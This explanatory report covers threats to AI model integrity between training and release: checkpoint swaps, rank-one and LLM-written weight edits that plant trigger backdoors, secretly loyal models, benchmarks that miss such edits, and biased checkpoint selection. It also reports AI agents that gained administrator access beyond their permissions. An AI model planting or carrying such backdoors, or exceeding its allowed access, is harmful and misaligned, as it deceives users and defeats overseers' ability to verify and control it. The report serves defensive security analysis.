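# Checkpoint substitution and direct weight editing between training and release

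## From the end of training to release: files, steps and people

Checkpoint substitution means replacing one saved copy of an AI model with another. Direct weight editing means changing the numbers inside a saved copy without further training. Either can happen after training ends and before customers or the public start using the model. During that period, the model is a set of files that staff, scripts and AI agents copy and rewrite several times. Developers, auditors and buyers therefore need to know whether the model that shipped is the one that went through safety testing.

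A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a long series of tables of weights (matrices), and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. A weight file contains billions of small fractions, and an engineer cannot tell by reading them what the model will do. *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from the US research organisation RAND, compares tampering with weights to tampering with a program's source code, and warns that the resulting misbehaviour can be silent and hard to detect.

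### An example release

In a hypothetical release, a developer has trained a model with 70 billion weights, also called parameters, and stores each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. The weights take up 140 GB, which the developer splits into 30 files of about 4.7 GB each. Many of the model's matrices are 8,192 by 8,192.

The developer also has one adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model and that the developer can merge into it permanently. Adapters take little compute to train because they have few weights. For a weight matrix W, this adapter has an 8,192 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 8,192 matrix A, and the changed matrix is W + BA. The adapter's rank is 16. A rank-one edit, the smallest change of this kind, adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to W.

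| Part of the example release | Size |
|---|---|
| Full set of weights at 16 bits | 140 GB in 30 files |
| One matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 | 67,108,864 weights, about 134 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter, for one such matrix | 262,144 numbers, 0.4% of the matrix |
| Rank-one edit of one such matrix | 16,384 numbers, about 33 KB |
| 4-bit version of the whole model | about 40 GB |

A rank-one edit can change all 67 million entries of a matrix, yet 33 KB is enough to describe it. Adding the edit to the matrix doesn't change the file's size, so checking the size won't reveal it.

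### The steps in order

During training, the training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that moment. Checkpoints let a run resume after a hardware failure, and by the end of training the developer has many of them. The training program writes these files under its own account, but engineers with access to the same storage can usually write there too, as can an intruder who has stolen an engineer's credentials.

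Next, researchers or a script compare the last few checkpoints on a set of tests and pick one. This step may write only a file path or a label such as "final" to a settings file. Anyone who can edit that path or label can therefore change which model moves to the next step without changing any weights, and a script that sorts file names wrongly can do the same by accident.

Many developers then perform a merge, which either adds an adapter into a model's weights or combines several checkpoints into one. In the example, a merge script reads the 140 GB of weights and the adapter, then writes a new 140 GB set of weights. The merge is supposed to change the matrices that the adapter covers, so they no longer match anything the training run saved. If the script uses last week's adapter, or applies the right one twice, it still writes 30 well-formed files of the expected size. Any person or agent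 with write access to the adapter's folder can cause a bad merge, even without access to the main weights.

The result is the release candidate, the checkpoint put forward for final evaluation and approval. Staff or an automated system copy it to test servers, run the evaluations and log the results. Evaluation does not require changing the weights. The scores apply to whichever copy the test servers loaded, but if the log records only a model name or a folder, staff cannot later tell from it exactly which files were tested.

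Approval produces a record, perhaps only a ticket or database entry, that named people accept the results. The approved weights become the source checkpoint, the full-precision (here, 16-bit) weights from which the developer makes the shipped files. As of November 2026, people still make this decision. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study of how AI developers delegate their own research to AI agents, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found that senior staff and safety committees keep the consequential go/no-go decisions. They expect companies to start delegating some of these decisions soon.

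After approval, the files change again through quantization, which rounds the weights to a small set of values so that they can be stored with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run. Four bits allow 16 values. At half a byte each, the example model's 70 billion weights take 35 GB. The scaling factors that map the 16 values back to a useful range, and a few parts left at higher precision, bring the total to about 40 GB. A quantization program writes these files, often on a different machine and under a different team's account. Outsiders may also produce their own 4-bit versions of openly published models.

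Conversion rewrites the weights in the file format that the serving software requires. The conversion program may rename, reorder or split the matrices. Even when every weight keeps its value, almost every byte ends up in a different place.

Packaging then gathers the shipped files, which are all the files the developer publishes or loads for use. They include the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the numbered pieces a model works with), the chat template (which arranges instructions and messages into the single text the model reads), the configuration (which holds sizes and settings) and any code. An automated build system normally writes the package. Several of the files are short enough for a person to change in a text editor, and changing one can alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

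In the last step, the developer publishes the package on a public platform or loads it onto its own servers. Anyone with the publishing account's access token can write to the public page. To serve the model, a deployment system copies the package to many machines, and the administrators of those machines, including any who work for a cloud provider, can write to the copies.

Not all developers follow this order. Some evaluate the quantized model, and some merge twice. The order matters less than how many times a person or program writes a complete new set of weights. In the example, this happens four times before any plain copying: at the last training checkpoint, the merge, the quantization and the conversion.

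### Terms for checking files

A digest, also called a hash or checksum, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Flipping any one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the example's 140 GB changes the digest of the file that contains it. A manifest lists every file in a release with its digest. Comparing digests shows whether two copies are identical, but it helps much less across a merge or quantization, because the output files have new digests whether or not someone tampered with the program that produced them.

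Other records have to cover those steps. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key vouched for a digest or a manifest. An attestation is a signed statement about a digest, such as which tests someone ran on that exact file. Provenance is the record of which inputs, tools and people produced a file. It lets a reviewer trace the 40 GB version back to the source checkpoint. Some developers may also run a step inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment that can produce proof of what it loaded for outsiders to check.

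### Who and what can write to the files

RAND lists four routes to a manipulated model: compromised supplier components, insiders with access to development or deployment systems, unauthorised access through stolen credentials or weak isolation, and tampered build or packaging processes. It rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequence as high. All four routes give access to the steps above.

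Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the fullest account of the people behind such attacks in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They judge states the most likely attackers, because states have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rate two kinds of insiders as moderately likely. Junior engineers have hands-on access to weights and attract little notice, while executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They rank ordinary criminals low, because altering a model pays less than stealing it or holding a company to ransom. According to Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, these categories can also combine, since a state may recruit an employee or work through an AI system.

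AI agents, as well as people, can now write files. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Only some of those agents would have a reason to touch release files, and the figures do not show how many could. Still, an agent needs write access to repair a build script or run a quantization job. Agents have also gone beyond the access they were given. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents under test that obtained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

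Accidental script errors are probably the most common cause of a mismatch, though nobody appears to publish counts. They warrant the same checks as deliberate tampering, because the person comparing files at the end cannot tell at first which one caused the mismatch.

### Why a change at this stage matters

Much of developers' effort to guard against hidden behaviour goes into the training data. An attacker can slip poisoned documents into the data to try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Developers try to filter out the poisoned documents.

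Banerjee and Aarne calculate, as an example, how much more poisoned text an attacker must plant when the developer filters training data. Earlier research at Anthropic found that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (word-pieces), were enough to put a backdoor into the models tested. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still a tiny part of a 100-trillion-token training set, and Banerjee and Aarne use the calculation to show how accurate filters need to be. The filter does make poisoning harder, but someone who can write to the release files avoids it entirely. A direct edit involves no training examples, so a data reviewer has nothing to find. A substituted model may well have learned from poisoned data, but on the attacker's own machines, where the developer's filters never ran.

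The other difficulty is that a change made during quantization, packaging or loading may come after the last safety test. The published results would then accurately describe the model only as it was before the change. Testing again at the end helps, but it can only reveal behaviour that the tests happen to trigger.

One possible purpose of tampering is to give a model a secret loyalty, which can affect its behaviour only under narrow conditions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained a model further to favour one politician.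 It encouraged users to carry out extreme acts, including violence, only when they already showed extreme views that would benefit that politician, and otherwise behaved as a standard assistant. An evaluator who does not guess the condition may ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong, but comparing files does not require guessing it.

### The Banerjee and Aarne threat assessment

Banerjee and Aarne use the standard distinction in computer security between confidentiality and integrity. For a model, confidentiality means protecting the weights from theft, and integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to the weights, the training data or the surrounding systems. They argue that earlier RAND work on securing weights provides at least a partial framework for confidentiality, but that no equivalent exists for integrity.

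Preventing theft of the weights and preventing tampering both require good access control, but some defences help with only one. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows the theft of 140 GB of weights but doesn't block an incoming change of 33 KB.

Among attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning first, both in the large public datasets used early in training and in the smaller private ones used later. Poisoning public data requires no access to the company. They rank direct modification of weights lower because they consider it relatively easy to detect. For example, setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise sharply raises the model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, which developers can notice by comparing it with the values they log with each checkpoint.

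That reasoning holds for crude tampering but is weaker for a targeted edit, which need not leave zeros or noise. Experiments have shown that such edits can leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged. After the last checkpoint, there is also no logged loss curve to compare against unless someone measures the loss again, and merging and quantization shift the loss for legitimate reasons. The low ranking therefore doesn't justify skipping checks on the release steps.

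Among attacks on finished weights, Banerjee and Aarne single out the model swap as a concern. In this attack, an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. The swapped model can be fluent and capable, with no noticeable damage. They propose signing checkpoints, verifying provenance at each stage, having several people authorise a deployment, and periodically comparing the served model with reference digests. They concede that this is much harder during training, when the weights change constantly and no stable reference exists. Keeping a full record of every training step would also take a lot of storage. For the example release, 10,000 snapshots of the weights alone would fill 1.4 million GB. Once training stops, only a handful of versions matter, and a developer can record a digest for every one.

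The ranking is expert judgement, not a count of incidents, and it has changed. In October 2025, Banerjee's forum post *Secretly loyal AIs* rated automated research agents that devise new backdoor techniques for a malicious actor as the highest risk. The 2026 report puts data poisoning first. In the real attack it describes, a security researcher poisoned data by planting text in public code repositories, and the text later affected the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The report describes no confirmed swap of a leading developer's model. This is weak evidence that swaps are rare, because a developer that never compares its shipped files with its source checkpoint would be unlikely to notice one.

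## How small a weight change can alter behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct weight modification below data poisoning because they consider it relatively easy to detect. Whether they are right depends partly on how much of a model an attacker has to change. Mathematicians have worked out the minimum for simple networks, and in November 2026 three research teams published measurements on language models. In the smallest case, changing 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights planted a working backdoor.

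### A matrix and a rank-one edit

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. In the example release, an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W multiplies a vector x, which represents the text at one point in the model's calculation, to produce the vector Wx. Both vectors have 8,192 numbers. Each number in Wx is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x, with the weights taken from one row of W.

A rank-one edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ. Here u and v are vectors of 8,192 numbers each, and uvᵀ is the table of every number in u multiplied by every number in v. The edited matrix produces

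(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u

The dot product v·x is a number that measures how far the input x points in the direction of v. So v determines which inputs the edit affects, and u determines what it adds to the output. For instance, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the edit adds (0, 6) to the output for the input (2, 5) and nothing to the output for (0, 5). An input at right angles to v produces the same output as before, even when the edit has changed all 67 million entries of the matrix.

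An early use of such edits was to correct facts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, treats certain layers of a language model as a memory in which one internal vector (the key) retrieves another (the value). *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". The key represents "CEO of Apple", and the value leads the model to "Tim Cook". If Apple changed its chief executive, a developer could update the model with one rank-one edit, in which v would respond to the key and u would supply the difference between the old value and the new one. Other facts have other keys, so the edit should leave most of them unchanged.

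*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a public demonstration from 2023 by the company Mithril Security. The company's researchers used the same rank-one editing to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, state one chosen falsehood. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

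### The smallest change that shifts an output

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to one of a network's matrices that produces a chosen new output. They measure the size of the change by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The case of a single input is the simplest. Suppose the input reaches the matrix as a vector z, and the matrix's output has to shift by a vector d for the later layers to produce the new answer. The smallest change that does this is

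ΔW = dzᵀ / ‖z‖², with norm ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

This is a rank-one edit. No edit with a smaller norm can work, because a matrix of norm c multiplies a vector's length by at most c, and the edit has to turn a vector of length ‖z‖ into one of length ‖d‖.

For example, if an input has a norm of 50 and the required shift has a norm of 5, the weight change needs a norm of 5/50 = 0.1. If the entries of the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the matrix has a norm of about 8,192 × 0.02 = 164, so the edit is about 0.06% of the matrix's norm. Spread evenly, the edit would move each entry by about 0.00001, although saving the result at 16 bits could round away much of such a small change.

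The full theorem covers many inputs at once. Let each column of a matrix Z be the vector that reaches W for one input, and let each column of D be the shift that W's output needs for that input. The smallest change is then

ΔW = DZ⁺

where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that every matrix has. Inputs that should keep their old outputs get a column of zeros in D. Evans and Tanner show that the rank of ΔW cannot exceed the number of inputs whose outputs change. A change aimed at one input therefore remains rank-one, however many other inputs it has to leave alone.

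Protecting other inputs makes the edit larger, because the edit can use only the part of z at right angles to all the protected inputs. In the illustration, if that part has length 5 instead of 50, the required norm rises from 0.1 to 1, or about 0.6% of the matrix's norm. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, an edit can keep at most 8,191 independent directions exactly fixed while changing another. A deployed model processes far more varied text than that, so small side effects are likely.

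The theorem assumes that the layers after the edited matrix are locally invertible, meaning that, close to the current calculation, each final output corresponds to exactly one output of the edited matrix. Those later layers must also be able to produce the desired new output. Evans and Tanner tested the result on a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. For the fourth layer, the theorem gives a minimum norm of 0.104 for a change that switches the class. The smallest such change they found by training that layer alone had a norm of 0.110. For the fifth layer, the two figures were 0.105 and 0.112.

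Large language models do not strictly meet the invertibility assumption. For Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers with a linear approximation, and they describe the result as a sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate. The 0.06% figure is also only a guide to scale, because it uses assumed values for the input and the shift and covers one step of a calculation that a language model repeats for every token it writes.

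### When compression cannot activate a backdoor

Compression also changes weights, and an attacker can train a model so that a backdoor has little or no effect until someone compresses the weights. Evans and Tanner did this with low-rank compression, which keeps only the strongest components of a matrix. Before compression, their VGG16 image classifier put 10.1% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Reducing the rank of the final layer from 10 to 8 raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

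A second theorem gives a level of compression that is too small to do this. It uses two quantities. The margin γ is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score for a given input. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Any change Δθ to the weights that switches the predicted class must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

A change with a norm below γ / (√2 · L) therefore cannot switch the class for that input, whichever layers it touches.

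Evans and Tanner applied this to ResNet18, another image classifier, with a backdoor activated by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which puts the threshold at a weight change with a norm of about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, so the backdoor could not activate. Pruning 12% produced a change of 0.0135, so the guarantee no longer applied. The threshold is cautious, since the predicted class did not switch until 17% of the weights were pruned.

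The threshold is of limited use to a defender because it applies to only one input. Calculating it for a triggered input requires the trigger, and a defender who has the trigger has already found the backdoor. Evans and Tanner also estimated L from the network's behaviour near its current weights, which is weaker than proving a limit for every change of that size. For Phi-2, they estimate that compression down to a rank of about 1,900 to 2,100, out of 2,560, leaves outputs unchanged on the samples they examined. An input with an unseen trigger could have a smaller margin than those samples.

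### Backdoors made by editing weights

*BadEdit* (2024) adapted fact editing to plant backdoors. The method links a trigger word to an answer of the attacker's choice, whereas ordinary fact editing links a subject to a fact. The researchers tested it on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and on GPT-J. The attack needed 15 example texts and 120 to 380 seconds, and it changed roughly 2% to 3% of the weights. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, was close to 100% on most tasks. Performance on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%.

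Later models proved harder to edit this way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran BadEdit on two Llama-3.2 models and Qwen3-4B, using two classification tasks, with success rates from 0% to 40%. They suggest that newer, deeper networks dilute an edit to only two layers. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT2-XL has 48 layers and the newer models have between 16 and 36. The rerun is also an imperfect test, because several of the edited models classified ordinary texts little better than guessing. Still, it suggests that a method developed on one model may fail on another until an expert adapts it.

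By November 2026, general-purpose language models could do some of that adapting. A language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them from a plain-language request, without the gradient calculations that ordinary training uses. Researchers call this weight-space programming, and two teams tested whether it works for backdoors.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a target network and a description of the desired backdoor. The editing models had no examples from the task and could not run the target network. The three targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 image classifier, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights that sorted news articles into four topics. The backdoor for Qwen was meant to make it label any article as sports news if one particular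 word followed the article.

All five editors succeeded on the digit network, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights. Four succeeded on the image classifier. Only Astra succeeded on the language model. It changed 119,300 weights, 0.02% of the total, and the model then classified all 1,710 triggered test articles as sports. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, and the share of ordinary non-sports articles misclassified as sports rose from 0.70% to 0.95%.

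The number of weights changed was a poor guide to an edit's effect. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the same language model and produced no working backdoor. On the image classifier, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the successful edit that changed the fewest weights, but it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 91.96% to 69.47%. Wang and colleagues tested the edited models they received and did not keep a complete record of attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often a request for one succeeds. They do not report the financial cost.

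Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do report costs and repeated runs in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They used one editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a low reasoning setting. Unlike the editors in the other study, it had a few hundred labelled reviews and could test its edits on the target model within a budget. The targets were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B, which classified film reviews from IMDb or business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to turn positive verdicts negative when a certain symbol appeared at a specific place in the prompt, but not when a near-copy appeared, such as the symbol written twice.

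All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor. On average, 99.2% of positive reviews with the trigger came out negative, and the figure was 97.6% on the type of review that the editor had not seen. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in fees. The editor's first attempts raised errors on near-copies of the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points, and it revised the edit several times to bring this increase below 4 points.

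An edit can be small because it changes very few weights or because it changes millions of them very slightly. In one session, on Llama-3.2-1B, the editor rewrote a single neuron, which is one unit within a layer. Some of a neuron's weights determine when it becomes active, and others determine what it then adds to the output, much like v and u in a rank-one edit. The change covered 6,144 weights (about 12 KB at 16 bits), or 0.0005% of the model. In the other 17 sessions, the editor updated a whole matrix. One such edit to SmolLM3-3B touched 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries but changed its norm by only 0.54%.

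The review classifiers were small models with a simple task. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft edited models that act as agents and can run commands on a computer. Their edits used neurons that contribute almost nothing on normal inputs, which helps to explain why ordinary behaviour hardly changed. They altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases when the trigger appeared, and never in the benign tests. The AI coding agent Claude Code had discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026.

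| Edited language model | Change | Success with the trigger | Ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion weights (BadEdit) | about 31 million weights (2%) | 100% on film reviews | accuracy 57.80% before and after |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Wang and colleagues) | 119,300 weights (0.02%) | 100% | accuracy 94.79% before, 94.50% after |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sparsest session (Liu and colleagues) | 6,144 weights (0.0005%) | 99.8% on film reviews | no change in accuracy on reviews |
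| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (Zeng and colleagues) | seven neurons | at least 98.8% | no unwanted commands in benign tests |

### Small edits with broad effects

Each of these backdoors produces one fixed response to one condition, but an attacker might want a broader change, such as a general shift in the model's attitudes. The closest evidence that a small weight change could do this comes from trained adapters. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

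In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of computer code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. When they trained low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. Even a rank-one adapter moved the model's internal activity towards a direction that they associate with misaligned answers, while full training moved it away.

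A low-rank change can therefore have broad effects. But the rate was low, and the result does not hold for all data. Training all the weights on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned. The adapters also covered all the model's linear layers, so even at rank one they amount to many rank-one edits, and finding them required training. That requirement would not hinder an insider who can train an adapter and merge it into the weights, but it makes this method different from writing an edit directly.

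Direct edits can have wide effects when they release an ability the model already has. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) recounts an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which a language model edited 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper cautions that an editor may find such a change by search rather than by understanding the weights. This distinction matters for judging the editor's abilities, but it doesn't affect how well a backdoor works.

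Adding an ability the model lacks seems to be much harder. In *WeightBench* (2026), Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi tested five language models on 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights. None performed nearly as well as a gradient-based fix when repairing a language model. This offers only limited reassurance about backdoors, because a repair has to improve answers to many different inputs, while a backdoor only has to change the answer under one condition. The benchmark also barred the tested models from using gradients, which would be available to a real attacker.

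### What the results imply for frontier models

Nobody in these studies edited a model near the size of the leading commercial ones. The largest was Gemma-4-31B-IT, edited by Zeng and colleagues. The theory gives no reason to expect size alone to protect a model. If the input, the required shift and the typical weight all stay the same, doubling the width of a matrix doubles its norm, so the same edit is half as large relative to that norm. Those quantities vary between real models, though, so measurements are better evidence than this calculation.

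Zeng and colleagues needed only 23 example sessions to reach a 98.8% success rate on the 8-billion-weight model. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same number of sessions gave 51%, and about 2,400 gave 83.7%. The gap might come from differences in size, design or training, but three models are too few to tell. A 51% success rate would still be serious for an attacker's target, since the trigger may appear more than once.

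The triggers were also simple, each a particular word, symbol or name. The makers of the secretly loyal model described earlier trained it to respond to something more complicated, its users' political views. None of the direct-editing studies produced behaviour that depended on a judgement like that. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) found that edits for harmless tasks could match ordinary fine-tuning but worked less well when the wording changed. A backdoor that must recognise an idea in many phrasings may have the same problem.

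For an agent, a simple backdoor may be enough to cause harm. Zeng and colleagues point out that a command of a few word-pieces can download and run a much longer program. The harm then depends on the agent's permissions, not on how much the attacker stored in the weights. Someone with write access to a frontier model could probably plant a short, fixed response with a small edit, but there is much less evidence that a small edit could install a lasting hidden goal.

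### Why benchmark scores can miss an edit

Running the same benchmarks on two copies of a model may not reveal that one has been edited. Liu and colleagues compared their 18 edited models with the originals this way and found shifts that they consider to be within normal noise. Across seven multiple-choice tests with 6,026 questions, the average score changed by 0.07 percentage points. A standard measure of how well the models predict text worsened by 0.43%. On school-level mathematics problems, the average score fell by 0.9 points, or by 1.7 points under a stricter marking rule.

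An average can also hide errors that cancel out. When Liu and colleagues tested edited Llama models on ordinary reviews of the type not used for editing, the models misclassified more positive reviews than before but fewer negative ones. Overall accuracy changed by 0.09 points, although about 46 predictions in each set of roughly 4,000 had flipped. Comparing the original and edited models answer by answer would have revealed more than comparing their scores. On ordinary reviews, though, even that would have missed the single-neuron edit, which changed none of the answers.

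A benchmark measures behaviour only on its own questions, and many different sets of weights can give the same answers to those. If an edit changes behaviour only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and one prompt in a million contains it, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Matching scores therefore cannot show that two models are identical, although a large drop in scores is good evidence that something has changed.

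Inspecting the weights directly works better. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that looks for suspicious neurons without needing a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. If 10 out of 10,000 models on a public platform carried such an edit, the detector would catch about nine of them and also flag about 970 clean models. It could help to decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of an edit. The detector also targets large changes to a few neurons, whereas most of the edits in Liu and colleagues' study made small changes across a whole matrix.

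A developer with a trusted copy of the weights can find every difference by exact comparison, whether the attacker changed one weight or 22 million. If the digests differ, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which matrices changed and by how much. Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct modification is easy to detect is correct for a developer who makes this comparison, but doubtful for one who relies on test scores. The comparison is possible only if somebody kept a copy, or at least a digest, of the exact weights the evaluators tested.

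## Choosing the release checkpoint among near-equal candidates

Training usually leaves a developer with several checkpoints good enough to release. When their scores are close, whoever picks one can do so for a reason that colleagues don't know about. Exact comparison wouldn't catch this, because it only detects weights that differ from the approved ones.

### Why training leaves several candidates

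Developers often run the last stages of training more than once. One run may train on more computer code and another on more conversation. If the developer trains the model by rewarding good answers, the runs may weight correctness, safety and users' approval differently. Any of a run's last few checkpoints could serve as the stopping point. Even runs with identical data and settings can differ, because they may use different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, call the choice between several final candidates "a very common scenario". The candidates tend to excel at different tasks but perform about equally well overall.

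Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines it as the existence of many models that perform similarly on a chosen metric but differ in their individual predictions or other properties. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the related term underspecification for training procedures whose data and tests do not single out one model. Differences in any kind of behaviour can matter, but only about 24% of the papers reviewed in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) look beyond conflicting predictions and explanations.

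*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search among equally accurate models for one that discriminates less. Someone could use the same methods to find a model with an unwelcome trait.

Language models trained from different seeds differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models five times, changing only the seed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a share of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, although randomness in generating answers probably explains part of that gap.

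*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 models, with a billion weights each, failed to refuse about 3,200 prompts written to get around safety training. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, and 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Release candidates often share a pretraining run because that stage is expensive, so they would tend to fail on the same prompts. They differ more in their overall failure rates. The seed used after pretraining accounted for 19% of the variance in those rates across the 150 models.

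Both experiments used small models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Seeds alone may therefore produce less variety among frontier candidates, but changes to the data mix or rewards probably add more.

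### When two scores count as a tie

Suppose a candidate answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The questions are only a sample of those the developer might have asked, so the score has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If two such scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.8 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.5 points. Candidates that score 79%, 80% and 82% therefore don't differ significantly.

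Candidates normally answer the same questions, and this allows a more precise comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, because an easy set of questions helps both of them and the effect largely cancels out. If each score has a standard error of s and the models' results correlate at r across the questions, the standard error of the difference is

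s × √(2(1 − r))

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured r among fine-tuned versions of one small model and found 0.40 on a set of school mathematics problems and 0.94 on a broad multiple-choice test. In the example, those values give standard errors of 1.4 and 0.4 points. Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the standard error. For a test of 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4% for a question-by-question comparison and 1% to 2% with averaging.

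Better testing therefore breaks some ties, and a developer should try it before settling the rest another way, but many ties will remain. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and places 13 in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the data. It also estimates that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high, because picking the top score selects for luck as well as ability. On a different leaderboard, Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models and found statistical support for only three.

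### How far selection can shift a hidden trait

Suppose ten candidates tie on the official tests, and a trait those tests don't cover is normally distributed among them. Someone who privately measures the trait and picks the most extreme candidate in the desired direction gets, on average, a model about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose the trait is how often a model agrees with a user's false statement, and the candidates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

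| Tied candidates | Average gain from picking the highest, in standard deviations | Expected rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.1% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 14.0% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds only one standard deviation to the gain. If the candidates hardly differ, even 2.5 standard deviations is a small change. Errors in the private measurement reduce the gain further. If each candidate's rate came from a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the expected result for ten candidates would fall from 13.1% to about 12.8%.

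An honest choice can also shift a hidden trait. If the trait correlates at 0.5 with the score the developer selects on, picking the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints raises the trait by 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations on average.

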